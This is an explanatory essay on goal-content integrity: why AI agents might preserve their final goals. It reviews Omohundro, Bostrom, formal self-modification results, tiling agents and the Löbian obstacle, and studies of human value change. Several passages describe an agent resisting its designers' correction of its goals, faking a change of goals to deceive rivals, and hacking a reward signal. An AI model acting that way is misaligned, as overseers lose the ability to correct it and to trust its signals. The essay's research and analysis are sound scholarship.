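# Goal-content integrity: would a smarter AI keep its values when humans do not?

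## What is goal-content integrity, and why would an AI have it?

Goal-content integrity means keeping one's final goals unchanged, as a way of achieving more of them. AI safety researchers use the term in connection with the prediction that a sufficiently capable AI will tend to resist changes to its final goals, whether the changes come from its makers, an attacker or its own attempts to improve itself. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro set out the argument for this prediction in *The Basic AI Drives*, which he posted online in 2007 and published in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). People do not obviously behave this way, since their values shift over a lifetime and across generations, often without much resistance. Whether this difference is relevant to AI depends first on why an AI would be expected to preserve its goals.

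A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake ("value" means the same thing here). An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a final goal. Bostrom gives the example of filing a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to file taxes for its own sake, but people with very different aims do it because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

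A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximizer, a standard example in this literature, the number is how many paperclips exist. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies each possible outcome's number by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility.

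Omohundro's argument that an AI would have a utility function relies on a result from economics that an agent whose preferences do not fit one can lose resources and get nothing back. Suppose you prefer Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. You will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere you like better. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to look for such weaknesses in itself and remove them, including ones nobody had exploited yet, provided the repair did not take too many resources. The argument is an idealization and does not cover systems without reasonably stable preferences.

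### The argument

Omohundro began with self-modification, in which an agent changes its own code, goals or way of choosing, or builds a successor that differs from it. In a March 2008 talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he pointed out that such changes have lasting consequences. An agent that makes its own algorithms more efficient benefits at every later step. But if it accidentally alters its goal in the process, it may behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. A capable agent therefore has equally strong reasons to improve itself and to be careful when doing so.

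His example is an agent that loves books until a mutation in its code, or a suggestion from a malicious "arsonist" agent, gives it the goal of burning them. The agent then works to destroy the books it used to look after, with all the skill it had before.

Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The agent judges possible futures by the final goal it has now.
2. What the agent does later will depend on the goal it has later.
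3. A later self with a different final goal will usually serve the present goal worse.
4. So the agent has a reason, now, to prevent the change.

In a better-known version, someone offers Gandhi, a pacifist, a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he does not want people to die, and he can see that if he wanted to kill, he would probably do it. He might be content with his new outlook after taking the pill, but he makes the decision with the values he has now. His concern for the potential victims is enough reason to refuse, even if he has no special attachment to his own character.

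The argument for goal-content integrity rests mainly on the claim that an agent judges the future by its present goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) briefly defend this claim in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). A paperclip maximizer that is considering whether to care about thumbtacks instead needs some criterion for deciding which goal is better. It has not switched yet, so its only criterion is how many paperclips each choice leads to. If it has enough wire for a thousand of either, keeping its goal gives a thousand paperclips, while switching gives a thousand thumbtacks and no paperclips. It therefore judges that keeping its goal is better.

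In symbols, write U for the present utility function and V for the proposed one. The agent keeps U whenever

E[U | keep U] > E[U | adopt V],

where E stands for the expected value. U does the scoring on both sides. How happy the agent would be with V, once it had V, does not enter into it. (Later formal work examines agents that score the future some other way.)

Wireheading looks like a counterexample to goal-content integrity. The name comes from experiments in which rats with wires in their pleasure centers refused food and sex and kept pressing the button that stimulated them. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its utility function is the number in the register, the robot can forget about chess and increment the register, but this gains it nothing if the function counts actual games won. Miller and his co-authors conclude that a machine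 that tampers with its counter still has its final goal, and that observers were wrong about what that goal was. This seems right, but it means that an agent's makers may discover its final goal only after it has done something strange.

### What Bostrom added

Bostrom made the argument part of a broader claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for so many different final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes goal-content integrity, self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He also disliked Omohundro's word "drive." Omohundro meant only a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, but Bostrom thought the word suggested a felt urge, the sort people resist by willpower. He used the example of filling out a tax return to show that an instrumental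 goal need not involve such an urge.

He also restricted the claim to final goals. An intelligent agent will change its instrumental goals all the time as it learns. For example, a paperclip maximizer that plans to buy steel should drop the plan if it finds cheaper wire. So whether an AI system readily changes a plan or clings to it is not evidence about goal-content integrity, unless there is some reason to think the plan was a final goal.

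Bostrom argues that for software agents, keeping their goals is in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. Survival seems more fundamental for humans, but he thinks this is because it is usually one of our final goals. A program can move to different hardware or copy itself exactly, so losing one copy may hardly matter to its goals. Advanced agents might also swap memories, download skills and redesign their personalities. Bostrom suggests that in a population like that, it might make more sense to tell individuals apart by their final goals than by their bodies or memories, and continuity of goals would then be a key part of survival. An agent of this kind could accept deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on, but would have much less reason to accept an edit that left it running with a different goal.

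By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He holds that more or less any level of it could go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. Other things equal, a more intelligent agent is also more likely to notice the instrumental reasons it has. These claims suggest that a smarter paperclip maximizer would still want paperclips and would better understand why it should protect that goal. One might object that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom does not rule out that such truths exist, but he replies that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

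### When an agent would change its goals anyway

Omohundro and Bostrom both think an AI's reason to keep a goal can be outweighed. Omohundro listed three situations in which this happens and Bostrom listed four, and their lists overlap considerably.

Some goals are about the agent's own goals. Omohundro's example is a utility function that counts the total time during which the utility function stored inside the agent has the value zero. The best way to score well is to overwrite the stored function. Omohundro thought this example was obscure and that nobody would want to build such an agent. Bostrom gives a more familiar case, an agent whose final goal is to have particular motives, for example to act out of compassion. A goal can also undermine itself without being about goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) describes an agent with two buttons that wants only to press the left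 one as many times as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want only to press the right button, and pressing the right button switches the desire back. The agent can't pursue its goal without giving it up, so it should press the left button.

Another exception is that an agent may delete part of its utility function to save memory and processing. It has a reason to do so if those resources matter more to it than the chance that the part will ever affect a decision. Suppose an agent wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. Once it proves the conjecture, it no longer needs the part of its utility function that applies if the conjecture is false. Omohundro thought such cases were unlikely to matter much, and they seem unlikely to change an agent's behavior dramatically, since the agent deletes only what it does not expect to use.

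The more serious exceptions involve other agents. Omohundro credits one to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict may want to deter attack by threatening revenge, but revenge takes resources and may be pointless once the attack has happened. Its opponent knows this and ignores the threat. If the agent adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, and can show the opponent that it has, the threat becomes believable. Bostrom describes a cooperative case. An agent that others do not trust misses out on good deals, so it might make keeping its commitments a final goal and let its partners verify the change. He adds that others may have preferences about an agent's goals, which can give the agent a reason to change those goals to satisfy or frustrate the preferences.

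Miller and his co-authors build their paper around cases in which an agent serves its current goals by changing them. In their blackmail scenario, a paperclip maximizer realizes that some group could credibly threaten to destroy a great many paperclips unless it meets their demands. Giving in might well lose fewer paperclips than refusing, but an agent known to care only about paperclips is a good target, because it will give in whenever that saves paperclips. So before any threat arrives, it rewrites its utility function to attach an enormous penalty to giving in to blackmail, and lets potential blackmailers see the change. They now have nothing to gain from threatening it, so they leave it alone. The agent has changed its final goals, and it expects more paperclips than if it had kept the old ones.

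For this to work, the agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and the others must be able to observe at least part of the new function. The agent must also get the wording right, which is difficult because a rule against giving in has to distinguish a rival who refuses to accept less than $80 of a $100 split, and so looks something like a blackmailer, from a barista who refuses to hand over a latte until you pay $3.95. The agent would do even better by faking the change. It could keep its old goal and convince everyone otherwise, or hide a mechanism that restores the old goal later. Other agents would know this and demand evidence that is hard to forge.

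The argument also explains these cases, because each change serves the agent's old goal. But they weaken the prediction from "a capable agent will keep its final goals" to "a capable agent will keep them unless changing them is better by its present standards." How often that happens depends on what other agents are around. Miller and his co-authors expect an agent far more powerful than any other to leave its goals alone. They expect one that faces a few powerful rivals to make some changes, and one in ruthless competition among equals to give up almost everything it originally cared about in order to survive.

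An agent can approve of each change to its goals and still end up with goals it would originally have rejected. In one thought experiment, a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance. Each adopts a utility function that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, because each expects this to produce more of its favorite object. A more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless the two adopt its values. They agree, because under their mixed goals the extra thumbtacks they gain by joining it outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer is now hostile to paperclips, even though each change made sense given its goals at the time. The proposed remedy is for it to include in the first change a rule to refuse any later change that its original utility function would score as a loss, although potential allies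 may not want a partner that still judges changes by its old goals.

### The timing problem

So far the dispute has been over how often other considerations outweigh the reason to keep a goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute that having a goal requires an agent to keep it. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom rely only on means-rationality, since they want their conclusion to hold for agents with any goals. But Southan and his colleagues argue that means-rationality only requires an agent to take the means to goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so there is no moment at which the agent has the goal and fails to take a required means to it.

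Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires you to take the means to your ends, or only to avoid intending an end without intending the means you believe it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* gives the example of a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes this requires killing a rival. On the "wide-scope" view, the ruler can comply with rationality by intending the killing, revising the belief that it is necessary, or giving up the intention to stay in power.

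One critic replies with a simplified version of an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this and doesn't press the button. According to the timing argument, Marian has done nothing irrational, because she painted on the first day, while she had the goal, and stopped only once she no longer wanted a blue wall.

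The critic replies that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, not on the day this argument examines. When she decides, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button. Keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it, and she gives up that means while she still has the goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate this and call it the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to make sure now that you will later lack the means you need. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent then fails only after the goal is gone, and so never fails to achieve a goal it has at the time. The critic thinks this confuses failing to achieve a goal, which plenty of rational people do, with failing to take the necessary means to it, which is irrational and which Marian does on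 day one.

The critic seems to be right, at least about a goal like Marian's. She wants a blue wall whether or not she still cares about it tomorrow. If she wanted it only on the condition that she still cared, she would lose nothing by dropping the goal, and the timing argument would work. The disagreement is therefore largely about what it is to have a goal. Other critics illustrate the point with a choice between two actions that each produce ten paperclips now, one of which also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the next step's paperclips has no reason to prefer either action, but one that counts paperclips over its whole existence will avoid the action that changes its goal. Southan does not accept that the argument is only about shortsighted agents, and says it is not a prediction of what any particular agent will do.

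In discussing the paper, Southan has said that preserving a goal normally makes achieving it more likely, and that doing so can be rational and usually is. The claim is only that instrumental rationality does not forbid dropping a goal. Bostrom's thesis was about what intelligent agents are likely to do, so it needs little more than for goal preservation to be usually useful. The timing problem does threaten the stronger idea that any rational agent, however alien, must protect its goals simply because they are its goals. Southan allows that there may be other grounds for expecting a superintelligence to keep its goals, for instance if it cares about things roughly as humans do, but such grounds would not apply to every possible mind.

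Gallow asks how likely an agent would be to keep its desires if they were drawn at random from all possible desires. Gallow finds that in many simple decisions the agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, roughly because keeping them means its later choices will serve the desires it has now. Gallow therefore considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But this is a tendency that depends on the decision the agent faces, and Gallow does not think it shows that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

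## Can an agent that rewrites itself keep its goals?

Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent foresees how changing its goals would change its actions, and that it judges the result by its current goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when either assumption fails. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. It can choose any utility function without penalty. Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1, which the agent multiplies by a discount factor γ (gamma) for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a point of utility is worth 0.9 now if it is one step away and 0.81 if it is two steps away. The maximum discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10.

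The paper compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future with its present function, but it assumes that modifying itself won't change how it chooses later actions. A realistic agent also scores the future with its present function, but it predicts that its later actions will depend on the function it installs.

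Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, it can type a command that sets its own utility function to a constant 1. Suppose it expects to earn 0.6 per game and γ is 0.9. If it enters the command, it will have no reason to play well, and from the next game on it will earn only 0.1 per game as measured by its original utility function.

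| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later moves to come from | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future function | either self (the result is the same) | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present function | its present self | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present function | its changed self | 6 | 1.5 |

Keeping the goal is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 to all three agents. The hedonistic agent values switching at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, because its new function gives everything the maximum score of 1. The ignorant agent expects to play just as well after switching, so it values both options equally. The realistic agent expects 0.6 from the present game and 0.1 from each later one if it switches. That makes switching worth only 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.5, so it does not use the command.

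Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each result. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that assigns the maximum to every outcome (Theorem 14). An ignorant agent assigns exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident (Theorem 15). If a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version will choose actions as good as those the original would have chosen, judged by the original utility function (Theorem 16). It may still rewrite its code to run faster, but it won't make a change that it expects to reduce its utility.

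Realistic agents perform well almost by definition, as the paper acknowledges, because they are defined as maximizing the original utility function while taking self-modification into account. The more useful lesson is that intelligence alone doesn't determine whether an agent keeps its goals. A smarter hedonistic agent would only find the command sooner, and even an agent with an excellent model of its own code could plan with the ignorant agent's formula. Designers therefore need to know which of these agents they have built before they can predict what it will preserve.

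Theorem 16 covers only the situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a later version could behave badly in situations the agent expects never to reach. The theorem also does not rule out the agent hacking the chess program to report wins, because this changes what the agent sees, not its utility function. If the designers got the utility function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it, so it lacks corrigibility, which is the willingness to let its makers correct it, including its goals. Similarly, an agent whose utility function is meant to change as it learns what people want has a reason to stop learning and keep its current guess.

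### Small mistakes

A realistic agent in this model never makes a suboptimal choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it is only nearly perfect. Suppose that, judged from the first step, the agent's plan falls short of the best possible plan by at most ε (epsilon). They show that by step t the agent may have become so much worse that its expected loss from then on is as high as

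min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 by step 23 and about 1 by step 45. At step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have gained from then on.

Discounting causes this. At the first step, the agent multiplies a loss at step 67 by 0.9 sixty-six times, which shrinks it to less than a thousandth of its size. Losing all 10 points from step 67 onward therefore counts as a loss of less than 0.01, which an agent with that margin of error may accept. It could install a successor that performs perfectly for 66 steps and then does nothing useful. An agent that can't rewrite itself, and that comes within 0.01 of the best option whenever it chooses, would choose again at step 67 with the full 10 points at stake. With lighter discounting (γ = 0.99) and the same ε, the bound doesn't reach the whole attainable value until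 about step 918.

The agent never loses more than 0.01 by its own discounted standard. The result is still a problem for people who care about step 67 as much as step 1, and who gave the agent a discount factor only because planning far ahead takes too much computation. For them it would be value drift, a change in an agent's final goals over time that the agent did not choose for the sake of those goals.

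The bound is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to it, but they don't claim that typical agents would. They also assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time and that no human corrects it. So the result rules out a guarantee that a nearly perfect agent will stay nearly perfect, but we can't infer from it how fast real agents would get worse.

Errors of knowledge are less dangerous. If an agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is off by up to ε = 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same discount factor γ, and this limit is the same at step 67 as at step 1. Beliefs that are off by the same amount can cause a larger loss, about 1.65, but that limit doesn't grow either. An agent that optimizes perfectly never accepts a modification that looks worse by its slightly mistaken standards, so its goal stays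 only slightly wrong.

### Trusting a smarter successor

The agent described so far can calculate how well any future version of itself would do. It couldn't do this for a much smarter successor by predicting each of the successor's actions. If you could predict every move of a strong chess program, you could play as well as it does. The AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff therefore adopt what they call the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, an agent must be able to approve a successor by reasoning about the successor's general properties, without knowing exactly what it will do.

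Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) looks for agents that can rewrite themselves while passing on their goals. An agent tiles if it approves only successors that share its goals and standards, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The agents in the paper act only on mathematical proof, because Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were thinking of an AI that modifies itself a great many times. If each modification had an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining the AI's goals, there would be about a 63% chance of ruining them over a million modifications. Testing can't easily rule out risks that small, but a proof is as reliable as its axioms, however many times the agent relies on them.

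Suppose an agent reasons in a formal system T, a set of axioms and inference rules strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule.

1. Building the successor is an action, so the agent must first prove that it is safe.
2. To do that, it must prove that everything the successor does will be safe.
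3. It can't go through the successor's actions one at a time, because it doesn't know what they will be.
4. It does know that the successor will take an action only if there is a proof in T that the action is safe.
5. To conclude that the action really is safe, it needs the principle that whatever T proves is true.
6. The agent itself reasons in T, so T would have to prove this principle about itself.

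Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the last step. For any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true," then T can already prove P. If T could prove this conditional for every statement, it could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent T can prove the conditional only for statements it can already prove. That isn't enough for the agent, which has to trust proofs it hasn't seen.

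The proof uses a sentence L that says "if T proves L, then P." Assume T can prove "if T proves P, then P." Now reason inside T, and suppose that T proves L. Then T proves "if T proves L, then P." It also proves that it proves L, because proofs can be checked mechanically. So T proves P, and by the assumption P is true. This shows that if T proves L, then P, which is what L says. T has therefore proved L, and P follows.

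The agent could avoid this difficulty, known as the Löbian obstacle, by giving its successor a weaker system. If T+1 is T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, an agent that reasons in T+1 can trust a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can't trust another agent that reasons in T, so it has to build one that reasons in a still weaker system. An agent that starts with T+100 reaches T after a hundred generations. Starting at an infinite level doesn't help, because any descending sequence of levels eventually ends.

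Each step down also weakens the agent's reasoning. In a mathematical game, a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones, and the player eventually wins with any strategy. The standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove this for a hydra of any given height, but not for all heights at once. Adding the axiom that whatever the standard axioms prove is true makes it possible to prove the general result.

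Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways for an agent to approve a successor as strong as itself. One uses an endless chain of systems, each of which trusts the next but not itself. In the simplest version, each system can show that anything it proves can also be proved in the next, so it trusts itself after all, which makes it inconsistent. The repaired version makes the nth system's trust in the next depend on a condition, for example that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. The agent can check this condition for any particular number but can't prove that it holds for every number. The repaired chain is consistent, but an agent that uses it believes that set theory contains a contradiction.

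The other method adds an unknown whole number κ (kappa) to the agent's language. If κ is greater than zero, the agent may trust its successor's proofs, but when the successor proves that something is safe for κ steps, the agent accepts it as safe for only κ − 1. We can show from outside the system that κ may be as large as we like, so the agents can keep building successors for any number of steps. However, it is hard to see what κ would mean to the agent itself.

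The report presents both methods as partial solutions, and neither is a design for a real AI. It extends them only crudely to agents that reason with probabilities. Part of the difficulty is that new information can make a probable conclusion improbable, whereas it never undoes a valid proof. The report also has no good rule for how an agent with limited computing power should choose a successor. Such an agent can't find the best possible one, and accepting any that is good enough is too permissive.

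### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

One machine learning researcher objected that nobody had shown the obstacle would affect a realistic AI. People predict their own behavior reasonably well without proving anything. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method can decide such questions for every program. An AI could likewise restrict itself to modifications it can check.

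In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013), Fallenstein replied that people don't rewrite themselves billions of times. Suppose an emulation of a human brain tried to, using careful human judgment to decide which changes were safe. Fallenstein expected it either to end up with very different values or to stop early because it couldn't be confident enough in each change. Nor can the designers of the first AI check the code of its millionth descendant, which a much smarter system will write on principles they don't understand. They have to argue that the descendant will be safe because each generation builds only safe successors. The first AI has to be able to argue this way too, but Löb's theorem blocks this kind of reasoning.

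The reply is convincing about why human self-knowledge and ordinary program checking may not be enough, but it doesn't show that a capable AI would rely on formal proof. Another critic, in the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, said that one could as well model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, and asked why this model was more likely to be relevant. The response was that a precise model, even an unrealistic one, lets researchers say exactly what they can't yet do. The report's announcement makes a similar point using chess. Describing a perfect player with unlimited computing power doesn't give you a real chess program, but someone who can't describe such a player is probably confused about the game. This is a good reason to study the problem, but it isn't much evidence that future AIs will run into it.

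### Tiling with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that an agent that accepts high probability in place of proof doesn't face the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but he did not show that such an agent would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some first results for agents that maximize expected utility. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance.

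An agent can fail this test without wanting to change its final goals, because it may want to change how it makes decisions. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being the sort of person who pays is worth $45 on average, half of $100 minus half of $10. Once you have seen heads, paying loses you $10, and you should refuse according to the two most popular decision theories. An agent that follows either theory and expects the game has a reason to rewrite itself into one that would pay, even if all it wants is money.

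Updateless decision theory, proposed by Wei Dai in 2009, avoids this by having the agent do what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would be in. In one version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, specifying what to do in every situation. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because another policy always produces the same outward behavior without it. If both bring the same utility, the agent gains nothing by modifying itself.

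They do bring the same utility if the world is "fair," meaning that an agent's results depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. A world would be unfair if it punished agents for being written in C++ instead of Python, or if others in it rewarded an agent simply for having certain goals. But a world with a blackmailer who cares only about whether the agent would give in is still fair. An updateless agent could then refuse because it would have wanted to commit to refusing, without the change of utility function that Miller and his co-authors describe.

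This first theorem doesn't meet the Vingean principle, because the agent makes a single enormous decision and never has to trust a later one. In another version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, although green would be better for both. An agent that foresaw this would want to modify itself. If we assume that such failures never happen, we can prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself, but this comes close to assuming that it trusts itself.

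The paper's third theorem requires more reasoning from the agent. The agent knows that its later choices will follow its decision rule, but it doesn't have to know what they will be. The theorem also needs stronger assumptions. Each self-modification may change what the agent does in only one situation and may not set off further modifications. The agent must also avoid certain coordination failures, and it must not underestimate how good its best later action will be. Demski and colleagues compare this last requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

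They describe their results as mathematical sketches, which mainly lack an account of agents that haven't had time to work out everything their beliefs imply. Such an agent's early beliefs may be close to arbitrary, so what it would have wanted to commit to at the start is a poor guide to what it should do later. They also expect any realistic theorem about agents that learn to keep some limits on self-modification. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because most of the consequences are always still to come.

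## How much do human values change, and what does that show about AI?

The theorems above describe idealized agents. People are the only highly intelligent agents whose values researchers have followed for decades, and they seem to do little to protect their goals. In 1972, over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later, this view was so rare that researchers dropped the question from the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey.

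Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use this example to ask how such changes come about. Adults might have adopted new values. Or they might have kept their old ones until they died, while younger people grew up with different ones. Or many people might have had the same final goals all along and changed their beliefs about how to serve them. Someone who opposed these marriages out of concern for the children, for example, might have dropped the objection after seeing that the children were fine. Goal-content integrity is about an agent's own final goals, and in the second and third cases people would have kept theirs.

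### Change within one adult

Psychologists usually measure values by asking people how important they find principles such as equality, obedience or an exciting life. The answers are only a rough guide to final goals, since someone may want national security mainly because it keeps their family safe.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch adults through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They grouped the answers into nine broad values and compared each person's 2008 ranking of them with their 2020 ranking. The average correlation was 0.61, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the old order did not predict the new one. It was 0.64 among baby boomers and 0.48 among people born from 1980 on, although this youngest group had only 106 members.

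Much of that apparent change is probably noise. Leijen and colleagues also checked whether people who rated a value higher than others did in one survey still did so later. The correlation between surveys averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so most of the drop from 1 to 0.53 presumably comes from people answering the same questions a little differently each time. If that explains the whole drop, and the noise stays constant, the correlation for people's underlying values over the remaining eleven years would be about 0.44/0.53, or 0.83.

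Kiley and Vaisey separated noise from lasting change more directly. They used 183 questions about attitudes and behavior that the General Social Survey put to the same people three times over four years. If someone with a settled view happens to give a different answer in the second interview, their third answer should match either of the first two about equally often. If they have really changed their mind, it should usually match the second. One question was whether a woman who is pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered all three times, 257 switched between the first two interviews. About 129 of them would have kept the new answer by chance, and 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

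For most of the questions, Kiley and Vaisey estimate that less than 1 percent of people made a lasting change over two years. For about 40 percent of the questions, they found no evidence of lasting change. Young adults changed more on some questions. For instance, after age 30 people no longer made lasting changes in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative.

The method misses any shift that moves everyone's answers in the same direction, and four years is a short time. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer surveys that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Even a change of 1 percent every two years would add up over a lifetime. Still, these results make it hard to argue that adults' values are constantly drifting.

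Some lasting changes also have little to do with final goals. Of the 183 questions, the one about confidence in the executive branch showed the most lasting change. The evidence for it came from people first interviewed in 2008, under George W. Bush, and again in 2010, under Barack Obama. They may have judged the two presidents by the same values.

### Change between generations

If most adults' values are fairly settled, a society's values must change largely because younger people replace older ones. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that this is how American views on marijuana changed in these years. Views on gay marriage were an exception, since many adults changed their minds while leading politicians were publicly changing theirs. In the Netherlands, each generation cared more about pleasure and a comfortable life than the one before, but no generation's rating of them changed over the twelve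 years.

A large part of what looks like human value drift is a failure to pass values on. People can't copy themselves, and their children learn from many others besides their parents. An AI that can make exact copies of itself doesn't have this problem, although it may have a similar one when it builds a successor that works differently.

Societies also don't all change in the same direction. The World Values Survey questioned over 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and the countries' answers grew further apart on 27 of 40 questions. The share of Australians who called obedience an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent, while in Pakistan it rose from 32 to 49 percent. The gap grew most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, on questions about personal freedom. The survey doesn't follow the same individuals over time, so it can't show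 how much of the change came from adults changing their minds.

### Does learning change people's values?

The question about AI is what happens to an agent's goals as it becomes smarter, so the most relevant human evidence is on how knowledge and intelligence affect people's values. Researchers have mostly studied education, which is an imperfect substitute because university also changes people's friends and jobs.

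Graduates tend to have more liberal views on social questions, but they may have had them before they enrolled. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (Simon, 2022) examined this with British household surveys. On a five-point scale of support for gender equality, graduates scored 0.43 points higher than non-graduates. The gap fell to 0.18 when Simon adjusted for family background, earlier attitudes and other measured differences, and to 0.05 when she compared siblings. She concludes that most of the original gap reflects who goes to university. But the sibling estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.08 to 0.18, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the earlier 0.18.

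A natural experiment in Romania gives a clearer sign of an effect. Students there qualify for university by passing a national exam, and *Impact of university attendance on partisanship* (2022) compares people who scored just above the pass mark with people who scored just below it. Of those who passed, 86 percent went to university, compared with 21 percent of those who failed. Attending university led people to favor parties that experts rated about half a point more liberal on cultural issues, on a ten-point scale. The study found no sign of a liberal shift on economic issues.

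Scott's (2022) study of Britons born in 1970 found that a degree reduced authoritarianism and racial prejudice but moved economic views to the right, according to Times Higher Education's *Theory that university makes people liberal 'spurious'*. University therefore seems to change some attitudes modestly, though none of these studies can show whether students were persuaded by what they learned or by the people they met.

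A little evidence bears on whether intelligence itself affects values. PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism* describes research in which the sibling with more of the genetic variants associated with cognitive performance tended to be more liberal. Chance determines which sibling inherits which variants, so family background can't explain the difference. But one of the researchers, Edwards, cautioned that some of the variants may not be causes of intelligence.

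Arguments can change what people do. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 philosophy students to read and discuss an article on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. In the group that studied meat, the share of meal spending that went to meat fell from 52 to 45 percent and did not rebound in the two months the researchers tracked, according to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*. But it isn't clear that these students acquired a new final goal. Someone who already disliked cruelty to animals might have come to believe that buying meat contributes to it.

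### Why people let their values change

An agent has a reason to prevent a change in its goals only if it sees the change coming. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, argue that people generally don't. They asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten values. Some also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and others the ratings they expected to give ten years later. People of all ages expected less change than people ten years older reported. For example, 30-year-olds predicted less change than 40-year-olds remembered. In a smaller experiment, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favorite band in ten years, but only $80 to see, in the coming week, the band that had been their favorite ten years earlier.

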